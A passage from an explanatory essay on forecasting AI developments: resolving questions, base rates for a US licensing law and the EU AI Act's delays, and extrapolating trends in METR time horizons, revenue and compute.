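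Whoever resolves the question may have to show that something did not happen. This is hard for obscure bureaucratic events, as FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* notes, because finding nothing in a search is weak evidence. Statutes are easier because the government publishes all of them, but Congress often puts unrelated measures into very long bills, such as the annual defence act, so checking titles isn't enough.

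Questions with earlier deadlines can use the same official records, such as whether a committee in either chamber will approve a bill with such a ban by the end of 2027, or whether either chamber will pass one by the end of 2028. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of getting experts to propose linked questions that inform a larger one. A committee vote would probably change a forecaster's estimate of the law's chances, whereas another hearing would hardly affect it. But Sempere warns that short-term proxies have their own problems. After a serious accident, Congress might pass a law within weeks without any of the usual early signs.

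### A source that disappeared

AI Digest's survey included a question that nobody could settle. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking dangerous abilities, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, including persuasion, where the rating was medium. The survey asked whether OpenAI would report a persuasion rating of high or above, before safeguards, by the end of 2025. The median respondent said 40%. The forecasting site Metaculus shows a forecast of 15% for the same question, *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*.

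In April 2025 OpenAI stopped rating persuasion risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would deal with the risk in other ways, such as limiting the use of its products for political campaigning. The question named no other source, so the organisers couldn't resolve it.

The same change affected the other three areas differently. The questions on cybersecurity and model autonomy asked about a rise from low to medium, and OpenAI had already reported both increases. If it had released those models a few months later, they could not have been rated medium, because the company also stopped distinguishing low from medium, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The fourth question was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave it unresolved because the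 new framework tracked those risks differently, but Epoch AI lists the final answer as yes.

A fallback rule would have helped, though each rule has a drawback. Using the last published rating is simple, but it would have resolved the persuasion question as no without any evidence about later models. Independent experts could apply the old definition to new models, if someone pays them and the company gives them access. Cancelling the question avoids a wrong answer but wastes the forecasts. It can also distort the record if companies tend to drop a measure just before it would show bad results.

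The longer a question stays open, the more likely it is that the source needed to resolve it will disappear. If a source has a 5% chance of disappearing each year, the chance of losing it is about 23% over five years and 40% over ten. Even a well-run platform like Metaculus cancels roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems, according to FutureSearch.

### A percentage that was not a probability

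A question with clear rules can also mislead people about what the answers mean. In its first survey, in 2025, LEAP described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, no human freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and one AI agent can write a prize-worthy novel and negotiate the film contract. LEAP then asked what percentage of its panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched progress so far.

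On average, the experts predicted that the rapid-progress scenario would get 23% of the votes. In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues described this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. Bouchard (2025) first noticed the error, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, and compared it to treating a prediction that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that he will win the election.

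The fullest critique came from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, who distinguished three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

An expert's probability that progress will be rapid can differ from her probability that a panel will choose "rapid". Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

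To estimate the share of votes, titotal imagines a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 11 do if it isn't. With a 23% chance of rapid progress, the expected number is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20 people, which is 35% of the panel. LEAP scored this question by squared error, so the forecaster's best answer is 35%. Under absolute error, the best answer would have been 11 people, or 19%, because that is the more likely of the two results.

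The error can be even larger in the other direction. An expert with the same expectations about the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 6% chance. Nobody can turn the published figure into a probability of rapid progress without knowing how reliable each expert thought the panel would be.

The institute corrected the report within a month. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question correctly, but it remains unclear which question the respondents thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it, and titotal suspects that many others did too.

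The institute chose the odd wording so that LEAP could score the forecasts. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that even a panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happened can make a useful prediction of what his peers will say. titotal accepted that scoring matters, but would have asked for the probability of rapid progress directly and put the questions about the panel separately. That seems right, since the direct question takes respondents very little effort and is the one most readers care about.

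Bouchard also objected to the scenarios because they included no option below "slow", so an expert who expected AI to stagnate had to count that outcome as slow progress. One of the report's authors replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. The label "slow" therefore covered very different expectations.

### Defining artificial general intelligence

Forecasters have tried to avoid such disputes about AGI by defining it through tests. One long-running forecasting question requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a particular kind of Turing test and score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam. These criteria are easy to check because the tasks are short and have clear results. For the same reason, a system could meet them all and still be unable to do an accountant's job for a month, which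 is the kind of ability most people have in mind when they ask when AGI will arrive.

Broader definitions lead to arguments about whether AGI already exists. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says it does, by criteria the consultancy wrote in August 2025. It complains that Marcus, a critic of such claims, helped develop one definition and then turned to a stricter list of ten requirements. Forrester and Marcus can agree about everything today's systems do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

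Sempere reports that a colleague knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. He suggests asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index. An index is less affected by the flaws of any one test, but it takes more work to produce, and forecasters may get bored answering near-identical questions.

### Letting a later panel decide

LEAP took another approach in spring 2026. It asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

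- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. The date is easy to misread because it is conditional on AGI happening. Someone with exactly those views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

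A panel can apply a definition that no benchmark covers and consider evidence that didn't exist when the question was written. It also doesn't depend on one company continuing to publish a rating. LEAP's question about rapid progress specifies that if the panel no longer exists in 2030, the institute will recruit another with the same mix of fields, including 40% computer scientists and 35% policy experts.

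The weakness is that the experts are partly forecasting their own votes. Someone who predicted AGI by 2040 might still be on the panel in 2039 and could vote to make the prediction come true. New members could change the majority even if AI had not changed. No panelist can test a system on every office job, so many would vote on a general impression, which may depend on what other experts are saying. The question therefore measures when experts will accept that AGI exists, which could be years before or after a system meets the definition.

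*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgements. This allows forecasts to be scored now, without waiting for a vote, even on questions that may not resolve for decades. However, forecasters who all make the same mistake will all score well.

Organisers can reduce the circularity by choosing voters who made no forecasts and having them judge a random sample of occupations instead of AGI as a whole. The licensing question has much less need of these precautions, because its three lawyers would vote only if the text of the law was unclear.

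## Using base rates to forecast laws and other government decisions

Once the licensing question has clear rules, a forecaster can make a first estimate by choosing a reference class of similar past events and using their count to calculate a base rate. The forecaster then adjusts the estimate up or down for details of the present case, such as who is president.

Forecasters rarely need base rates to predict one model's score, because they can fit a curve to earlier results instead. New flagship models nearly always beat their predecessors, but that base rate doesn't help predict by how much. Base rates are more useful for other questions about a model, such as whether its release will be delayed. Forecasters usually have no curve to fit for a law, because Congress has either passed it or not.

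### Turning a count into a probability

Dividing successes by cases works badly when there are few cases. After three failures in three tries it gives a probability of zero, and nobody should be certain after three tries. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a better rule in the 18th century. If something has happened s times in n tries, the chance that it happens on the next try is:

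(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that, before any tries, every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. In effect, the forecaster adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record. After three failures and no successes, the estimated chance of success on the next try is 20%, and after 100 failures it is about 1%.

Many government decisions can happen in any year, so the forecaster also needs to convert a yearly rate h into a chance over t years:

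1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in four years is about 19%. This calculation assumes that the yearly rate stays the same and that the forecaster knows what it is.

Using the two formulas together gives an answer that is slightly too high. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for regulating AI, an early proposal for federal licensing. Three full years have passed without a licensing law, so Laplace's rule gives 20% for the next year, and the second formula raises that to 59% over four years. The second formula keeps the yearly chance at 20%, but each further year without a law would be evidence that the true rate is lower. After n failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next m tries is m/(n + m + 1), which here is 4/8, or 50%.

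That 50% depends heavily on how the forecaster counts. Counting two-year Congresses instead of years, with two failures so far and two Congresses to come, gives 40%, while counting months gives 55%. A forecaster who starts in 1956, when AI became a named field of research, has 70 years without a law and gets 5%. With so few cases, Laplace's starting assumption affects the result more than the data does, so larger reference classes are better.

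### Bills in Congress

The largest reference class is all the bills that members of Congress introduce. In 2021 and 2022 they introduced 15,234 bills and joint resolutions, and 362 (2.4%) became public laws, according to figures in Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024). The share was 8.4% in 1947 and 1948.

The rate may be lower now. TribLive reported that the current Congress enacted 79 laws in its first 14½ months, a pace that would produce about 130 from more than 23,000 measures. But Congress tends to pass more laws late in its term. Legis1 counted 101 laws after 534 days and noted that earlier Congresses since 2003 nearly doubled their totals after that point. This suggests a final count closer to 200.

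The share of bills that pass is also a poor guide to whether an idea becomes law. Members often introduce the same bill in both chambers, so one law can correspond to two bills. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, appears under a House number and a Senate number in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Congress also packs many proposals into one law, so a licensing rule could pass as one chapter of a defence act while the original bill counts as a failure. The average public law grew from 2.5 pages in 1947–48 to 24 pages in 2021–22, according to Brookings. But many successful bills do things hardly anyone opposes, such as naming post offices.

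Every bill that hasn't passed expires when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and two more Congresses will sit before the question closes. If each considers one licensing bill with a 2.4% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.976², or about 5%. With four such bills in each Congress, roughly the present number, the chance rises to 18%. This assumes the bills are independent, although rival bills on one subject tend to fail for the same reasons.

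### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

A smaller class contains the cases in which Congress created a system like the one in the question. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm cannot legally sell a product until a regulator approves it based on safety experiments.

The US requirement for drug approval took about five years to become law. A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 reached Congress in 1933 and stalled. In 1937 a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people. The company that sold it had tested its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. Congress passed the new law in 1938, giving the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to block a new drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. The 1938 system would satisfy the rules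 of the licensing question, under which a review counts even if it lapses when the agency misses its deadline.

Proposals for federal licensing of aircraft date from around 1919, but Congress didn't pass the Air Commerce Act until 1926, after years of crashes and with support from much of the industry. Congress acted much faster on nuclear power. It made nuclear materials a government monopoly in 1946, within a year of the first bill, and in 1954 let private companies build reactors under licence. Congress didn't need an accident to prompt it, because Hiroshima had already shown what the technology could do.

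All three systems arrived within about seven years of the first proposal, and by the end of 2030 the Blumenthal–Hawley framework will be slightly older than that. Three successes in three cases give 80% by Laplace's rule, which is far too high because the class contains only products that ended up with an approval system. No federal agency has to approve cosmetics, dietary supplements, toys or social media services before Americans can buy or use them. Adding these four lowers the estimate to 4/9, or 44%. Nuclear power should also be excluded, because its law passed faster than an AI law now can. That leaves two successes in six cases, for which Laplace's rule gives 38%. Choosing different products could easily change this estimate by 15 percentage points.

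Disasters affect when governments pass laws. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the ninth wave of the LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. If a disaster would raise the chance of a licensing law from 10% to 50%, the possibility of a disaster adds about six percentage points to the forecast.

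### AI bills and AI laws

Bills about AI are a closer comparison than bills in general. Members of Congress introduced more than 150 of them in 2023 and 2024, and none became law, according to Brennan Center for Justice figures cited by Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School. If Congress considers eight licensing bills by the end of 2030, and they are as likely to pass as those earlier bills, the chance that at least one passes is 8/159, or 5%.

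Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 25 AI-related federal laws between 2016 and 2025, more than in any other G20 country. The two counts differ mainly in what they include. A large spending or defence act with a section on AI can count as an AI-related law, even if the act is not mainly about AI.

A forecaster can use the 25 laws alone as the reference class. None of them requires approval before release. At 2.5 laws a year, Congress would pass ten more in four years, and the chance that at least one has such a requirement is 10/36, or 28%. The record on AI gives either 5% or 28%, depending on whether the forecaster counts bills or laws. Counting laws deals better with packages, but it assumes that a licensing requirement is as likely to get into a law as any other new kind of provision. That assumption is generous, because the largest companies in the industry would have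 to obey the requirement.

### The proposals in December 2026

Congress has several proposals that might satisfy the question, but none is law. Hashim and colleagues consider three of them serious: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use, while the other two would rely on independent organisations for testing.

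| Proposal | Sponsors | Before release | Would it resolve the question yes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | The developer must get approval | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators test the model, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Probably |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | The National Security Agency reviews the model for 30 to 60 days | Probably |
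| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | The developer must take part in Energy Department tests | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations check the developer, with no binding federal standards | Probably not |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to take part in the bill's tests to release these models, but it is less clear that they would have to pass.

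FRONTIER has made the most progress through the normal process, but not much. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original version with Lori Trahan in July. In September he hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might be ready for a floor vote in December, Saxena reported. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

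Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but they don't agree on what to pass. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes many competing proposals within the party. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Commerce Committee again, wants independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. An audit requirement would meet the question's criteria only if a federal agency also had to approve the release.

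Meanwhile, the administration keeps acting without Congress. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that in July it was considering an independent watchdog to vet models. Its AI task force has also told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. These measures could make a statute easier to pass, or they could make one seem unnecessary.

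### Weighing the answers

The estimates for the licensing question range from 5% to 80%:

| Reference class | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| All bills, one licensing bill per Congress | 5% |
| All bills, four licensing bills per Congress | 18% |
| AI bills, 2023–24 | 5% |
| AI-related laws, 2016–25 | 28% |
| Years since the 2023 framework | 50% |
| Approval systems, successes only | 80% |
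| Approval systems, with unregulated products added | 38% |

A forecaster can discard four of these estimates. The 80% comes from cases chosen for their outcome, and the 50% comes mostly from Laplace's starting assumption. The two 5% figures measure how often single bills pass rather than how often an idea becomes law, although the AI figure usefully shows how rarely such bills pass. That leaves 18%, 28% and 38%. The 18% deserves the most weight because it uses thousands of cases from the same institution. With half the weight on it and a quarter on each of the others, the average is about 25%. The weights are a matter of judgement, and reasonable people could arrive at anything from 15% to 35%.

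President Trump's opposition to new regulation lowers the 25% estimate, because he could veto a bill and Congress seldom overrides vetoes. Brookings's figures for each two-year Congress add up to 50 overrides of 454 regular vetoes between 1947 and 2022, or 11%. A 25% chance over four years is a yearly rate of about 7%. If the rate is half that until January 2029 and 7% afterwards, the four-year chance falls to 19%.

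The other is the gap between passing a law and enforcing it. The question requires a ban to be in force by the end of 2030, and most of SAFE AI's measures would start 18 months after enactment. Congress would have to pass a law with that delay by the end of June 2029, leaving the next president less than six months to sign it. At the same yearly rates, the chance of this is only 10%. For a law that took effect at once, the chance would stay at 19%, so a prior between the two, of about 15%, seems reasonable. The new Democratic majorities and the public's worries about AI are reasons to go higher, and evidence from other methods can move the figure further.

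### The EU AI Act

The European Union has already passed a broad AI law, and its history is a good test of what base rates could have predicted. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. Five other large EU laws make a plausible reference class:

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Months | Main start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | January 2012 | April 2016 | 51 | Kept |
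| Medical Devices Regulation | September 2012 | April 2017 | 54 | Postponed |
| Digital Markets Act | December 2020 | September 2022 | 21 | Kept |
| Digital Services Act | December 2020 | October 2022 | 22 | Kept |
| Deforestation Regulation | November 2021 | May 2023 | 18 | Postponed |
| AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | 38 | Partly postponed |

In April 2021 a forecaster would have known only the first two adoption times and would have expected the AI Act in the second half of 2025, more than a year later than it came. Someone who waited for the next three laws to pass would have expected it too soon. The Act was also much more likely to become law than a bill in Congress, because the Commission proposes relatively few laws and most of them eventually pass in some form.

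The Act's rules were to take effect in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring applied from 2 February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Most rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices a year later.

When the EU adopted the AI Act, it had postponed one of the four earlier laws whose start dates had arrived, so Laplace's rule gave a 33% chance of a delay. The EU postponed the Deforestation Regulation that December, which raised the figure to 43%. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main start date. It delayed that date by 16 months to 2 December 2027 and the start date for products by a year to 2 August 2028, according to National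 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

A narrower reference class, laws that rely on preparations by other bodies, would have given a better forecast. Both postponed laws were of this kind. One, for example, relied on enough organisations being approved to test medical devices. The AI Act's high-risk rules relied on technical standards and national authorities, and both were late, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. A lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most* called the original date practically impossible to meet. The rules for general-purpose models and most of the transparency duties needed less preparation and started on time. However, the right class is easier to notice after the fact, and two cases are a very small sample.

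Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed and no longer depend on when the standards are ready. But the EU extended companies' deadlines a second time under both its medical devices and deforestation laws. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly postponed deadlines and left the Act's real problems in place. A forecaster should therefore assign a substantial probability to another delay.

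### When a government will restrict a release

Governments can also restrict a model's release without passing a new law. In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

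If "by 2028" means by the end of that year, these figures imply a yearly rate of about 11% through 2028, 18% in 2029 and 2030, and 16% after that. The experts therefore expected pressure to restrict releases to grow over the next few years and then level off.

The 50% figure is much higher than the 15% prior for a licensing law, but the two are compatible because a single order about a single model from any of three governments would satisfy LEAP's question, and officials could use powers they already have. Respondents who expected early action pointed to the EU AI Act, which gave the Commission new enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. They also took Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. Those who expected later action argued that such restraint by companies gives governments less need to step in.

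Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this, because the company had already released the models. The administration soon lifted the controls. The order shows how quickly the executive branch can act when it doesn't need Congress. A forecaster who considered only how slowly statutes have passed would have underestimated the chance of such an order.

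### Whether AI is too new for base rates

Some people reject all of these base rates, arguing that the histories of drugs and aircraft are irrelevant because no earlier technology improved so quickly or could do so many kinds of work. The spread from 5% to 80% gives them some support, since a method that can produce either answer depends heavily on the judgment of the person using it. Sarma and colleagues make a related complaint that too few AGI forecasts have resolved for anyone to check their calibration.

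But saying a case has "no precedent" means that it differs from every available reference class in ways that matter, and a forecaster can ask which differences matter and in which direction. In the licensing question, the technology is new, but the bill will go through the same congressional committees, face the same veto and compete for the same floor time as any other. Someone who thinks AI will break the usual pattern should be able to name the reason, such as a likely disaster or unusually strong public worry, and say how far it raises the probability above 2.4%.

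If AI is so unprecedented that no past cases apply, Laplace's rule gives a 1/2 chance of a licensing law by 2030, and the same chance of a complete ban on AI or a law forbidding any regulation of it. Few people who call AI unprecedented believe all three estimates, because they have some knowledge of what governments usually do and are using it as an unstated base rate.

Other technologies seemed unprecedented before AI did. Nuclear energy did in 1945, and Congress put it under government control within a year. Forecasters who use technologies that shocked people at the time as their reference class would probably reach a higher estimate than those who use bills in general. *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop that used history in this way. Six professional forecasters and five policy experts received data on whether the US government or private companies had led projects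 such as the atomic bomb and the computer, and were then asked who would lead the development of advanced AI.

The critics have a stronger case when the question is about what AI itself will do. For example, if AI systems begin to automate most research, past rates of economic growth may be a poor guide to future growth, because the process that produced them will have changed. Legislatures change their procedures much more slowly, so their records should remain useful for longer.

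## Extrapolating trends in compute, money and capability

Base rates suit questions about whether something will happen. Other multi-actor questions are about quantities, such as how much AI companies will earn in 2030 or how much computing capacity the world will have. With several years of data, a forecaster can fit a curve and extend it, much as a developer extrapolates from small training runs to a large one. But no one sets an industry's revenue growth the way a developer sets the compute for its next model.

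### Fitting a growth trend

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the forecaster fits a line to the logarithms:

log₂ y = a + bt

Here y is the quantity and t is time. With base-2 logarithms, the slope b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/b.

METR's task time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, makes a convenient example. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these values:

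| Model | Release | Months since March 2023 | Task time horizon | log₂ of minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0 | 4 minutes | 2.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 21 | 40 minutes | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 | 3 hours | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 35 | 12 hours | 9.5 |

The best-fit line through all four points has a slope of 0.207 doublings a month, or one doubling every 4.8 months. Extended to November 2026, it gives 29 hours.

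The interval around that figure has to widen with distance, because a small error in the slope matters more the further the line runs. For a straight-line fit, the standard error of a forecast at time t is:

s · √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

In this formula, s is the typical distance of the points from the line, n is the number of points, and t̄ is their average date. In the example, s is 0.69 doublings. The 80% interval for November 2026 runs from 8 to 105 hours, a factor of 3.6 in either direction. For December 2030 the factor is 14. That is a minimum, because the formula allows for scatter around the line but not for the chance that the trend itself will change.

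### Choosing the window

Leaving GPT-4 out of the example shortens the doubling time to 3.4 months and raises the forecast for November 2026 from 29 hours to 72. By December 2030 the two trend lines differ by a factor of about 50, so the choice of starting date matters more than the scatter in the data for a forecast that far ahead.

The same problem appears in METR's own, much larger data set. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 196.5 days for all models since 2019 and 130.8 days for models since 2023. The first implies growth of about 3.6-fold a year and the second about 6.9-fold, which compound over four years to roughly 170-fold and 2,300-fold. Changing the test tasks also changed the recent trend. The older tasks gave almost the same doubling time for the whole period, but 165 days for models since 2023.

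Forecasters who can't decide between two trends often choose a figure in the middle. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says he did this in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. It did, and many of his forecasts were too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a similar compromise. The long-run trend implied a task time horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026, and the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours in case the recent trend was the right one. The forecast ranged from 15 hours at the 20th percentile to 40 at the 80th. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by November the best models were at about 40, the top of that range.

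A median between two trends is reasonable as long as the interval covers both. It also helps to look for why the trends differ. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of companies' compute. Spending on a new method can grow very fast only while it is a small part of the budget. The argument is sensible, and people can check the prediction because it has a date. By November 2026 the slowdown had not happened.

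### Scores that cannot pass 100%

Revenue has no fixed ceiling, but a benchmark score does, and a growth trend will eventually carry it past 100%. The usual remedy is to fit the line to the logit of the score:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit transform reverses the sigmoid, so a score that follows an S-shaped curve over time becomes a straight line. Todd writes that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. The first two rises are exactly equal on a logarithmic scale, since both are doublings. On the logit scale they are close, at 0.71 and 0.81, while the rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. Near 100%, a logit increase of 0.71 roughly halves the remaining gap, taking a score from 90% to 95%.

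FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how much the scale can matter. The best score around the end of 2024 was 2%, until OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24%. A year later it was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. Extending the change by one more year gives these forecasts for the end of 2026:

| Starting score | Straight line | Log scale | Logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 79% | 828% | 96% |
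| 24%, after o3 | 57% | 69% | 60% |

The actual score was 94% by September 2026, so a forecast on the logit scale was accurate only if it included the jump from o3. Two points can't establish a trend, and forecasters still have to choose a window even with a better scale. If faulty questions put the real ceiling below 100%, the forecaster should replace the 1 in the formula with that ceiling.

### Two errors in one revenue forecast

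Respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey also predicted the combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

The survey gave respondents a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. Epoch AI later put revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion ($5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic). Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to grow two- to threefold in a year. The median forecast implies slightly more, 3.4-fold growth from the figure they saw.

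Correcting one error at a time separates the two:

| | Baseline | Growth | Revenue at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | $4.7 billion | 3.4× | $16 billion |
| Better baseline, same growth | $6.4 billion | 3.4× | $21.8 billion |
| Outcome | $6.4 billion | 4.8× | $30.4 billion |

The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast, the product of a factor of 1.36 from the stale baseline and a factor of 1.40 from growth. Measured in logarithms, the baseline therefore caused nearly half the error. For someone who assumed only twofold growth, it caused about a quarter of the error.

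Forecasters could have avoided part of the baseline error without newer data by extrapolating over the 16 months from August 2024 to December 2025 instead of 12. Threefold yearly growth over that period multiplies the old figure by 3^(16/12), or 4.3, which gives $20 billion.

The error in the growth rate was harder to avoid. Leading AI companies' combined revenue grew more than ninefold in 2023–2024, according to Epoch AI. Over two full years, that is a little over threefold a year, close to what respondents assumed. Growth then sped up, so extending the trend correctly from the better baseline would still have given too low a forecast, about $19 billion.

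Growth has since sped up again. Another tripling would have brought the three companies to $91 billion at the end of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd. If the three companies kept growing at the 2025 rate of 4.8-fold a year, they would earn more than $70 trillion in 2030, over twice the size of the US economy. Growth has to slow before then, but forecasters can't tell from past figures when it will.

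### Computing capacity

Growth in computing capacity has already slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip, it grew about sixfold. Someone who extended the 2023 rate for three more years would have expected quarterly sales to grow 216-fold by the end of 2026, whereas growth of 2.5-fold a year gives about 16-fold. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips ship in volume.

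Readers can easily misread an interval for past growth as a forecast. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data from January, estimates that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. The later figure of 2.5 is outside that interval, though the two are not strictly comparable, because the later figure describes new sales rather than total capacity. The interval also covered only the average rate over a window that included the 2023 boom, not the next year's growth.

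According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Comparing such trends can show that a forecast is impossible. Suppose the largest training run uses 1% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the compute used by the largest run grows fivefold a year and total capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share doubles every year and would pass 100% in the seventh year. Long before then, growth in training compute has to slow or total capacity has to grow faster.

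### METR's task time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a logistic curve:

P(success) = σ(α − β · log₂ of the human time)

The 50% task time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%, and METR also reports an 80% version. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. An agent with a two-hour time horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would. Its chance of success can also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always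 failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR uses an exponential trend because it fits the results better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so the data are not enough to estimate the curve's ceiling.

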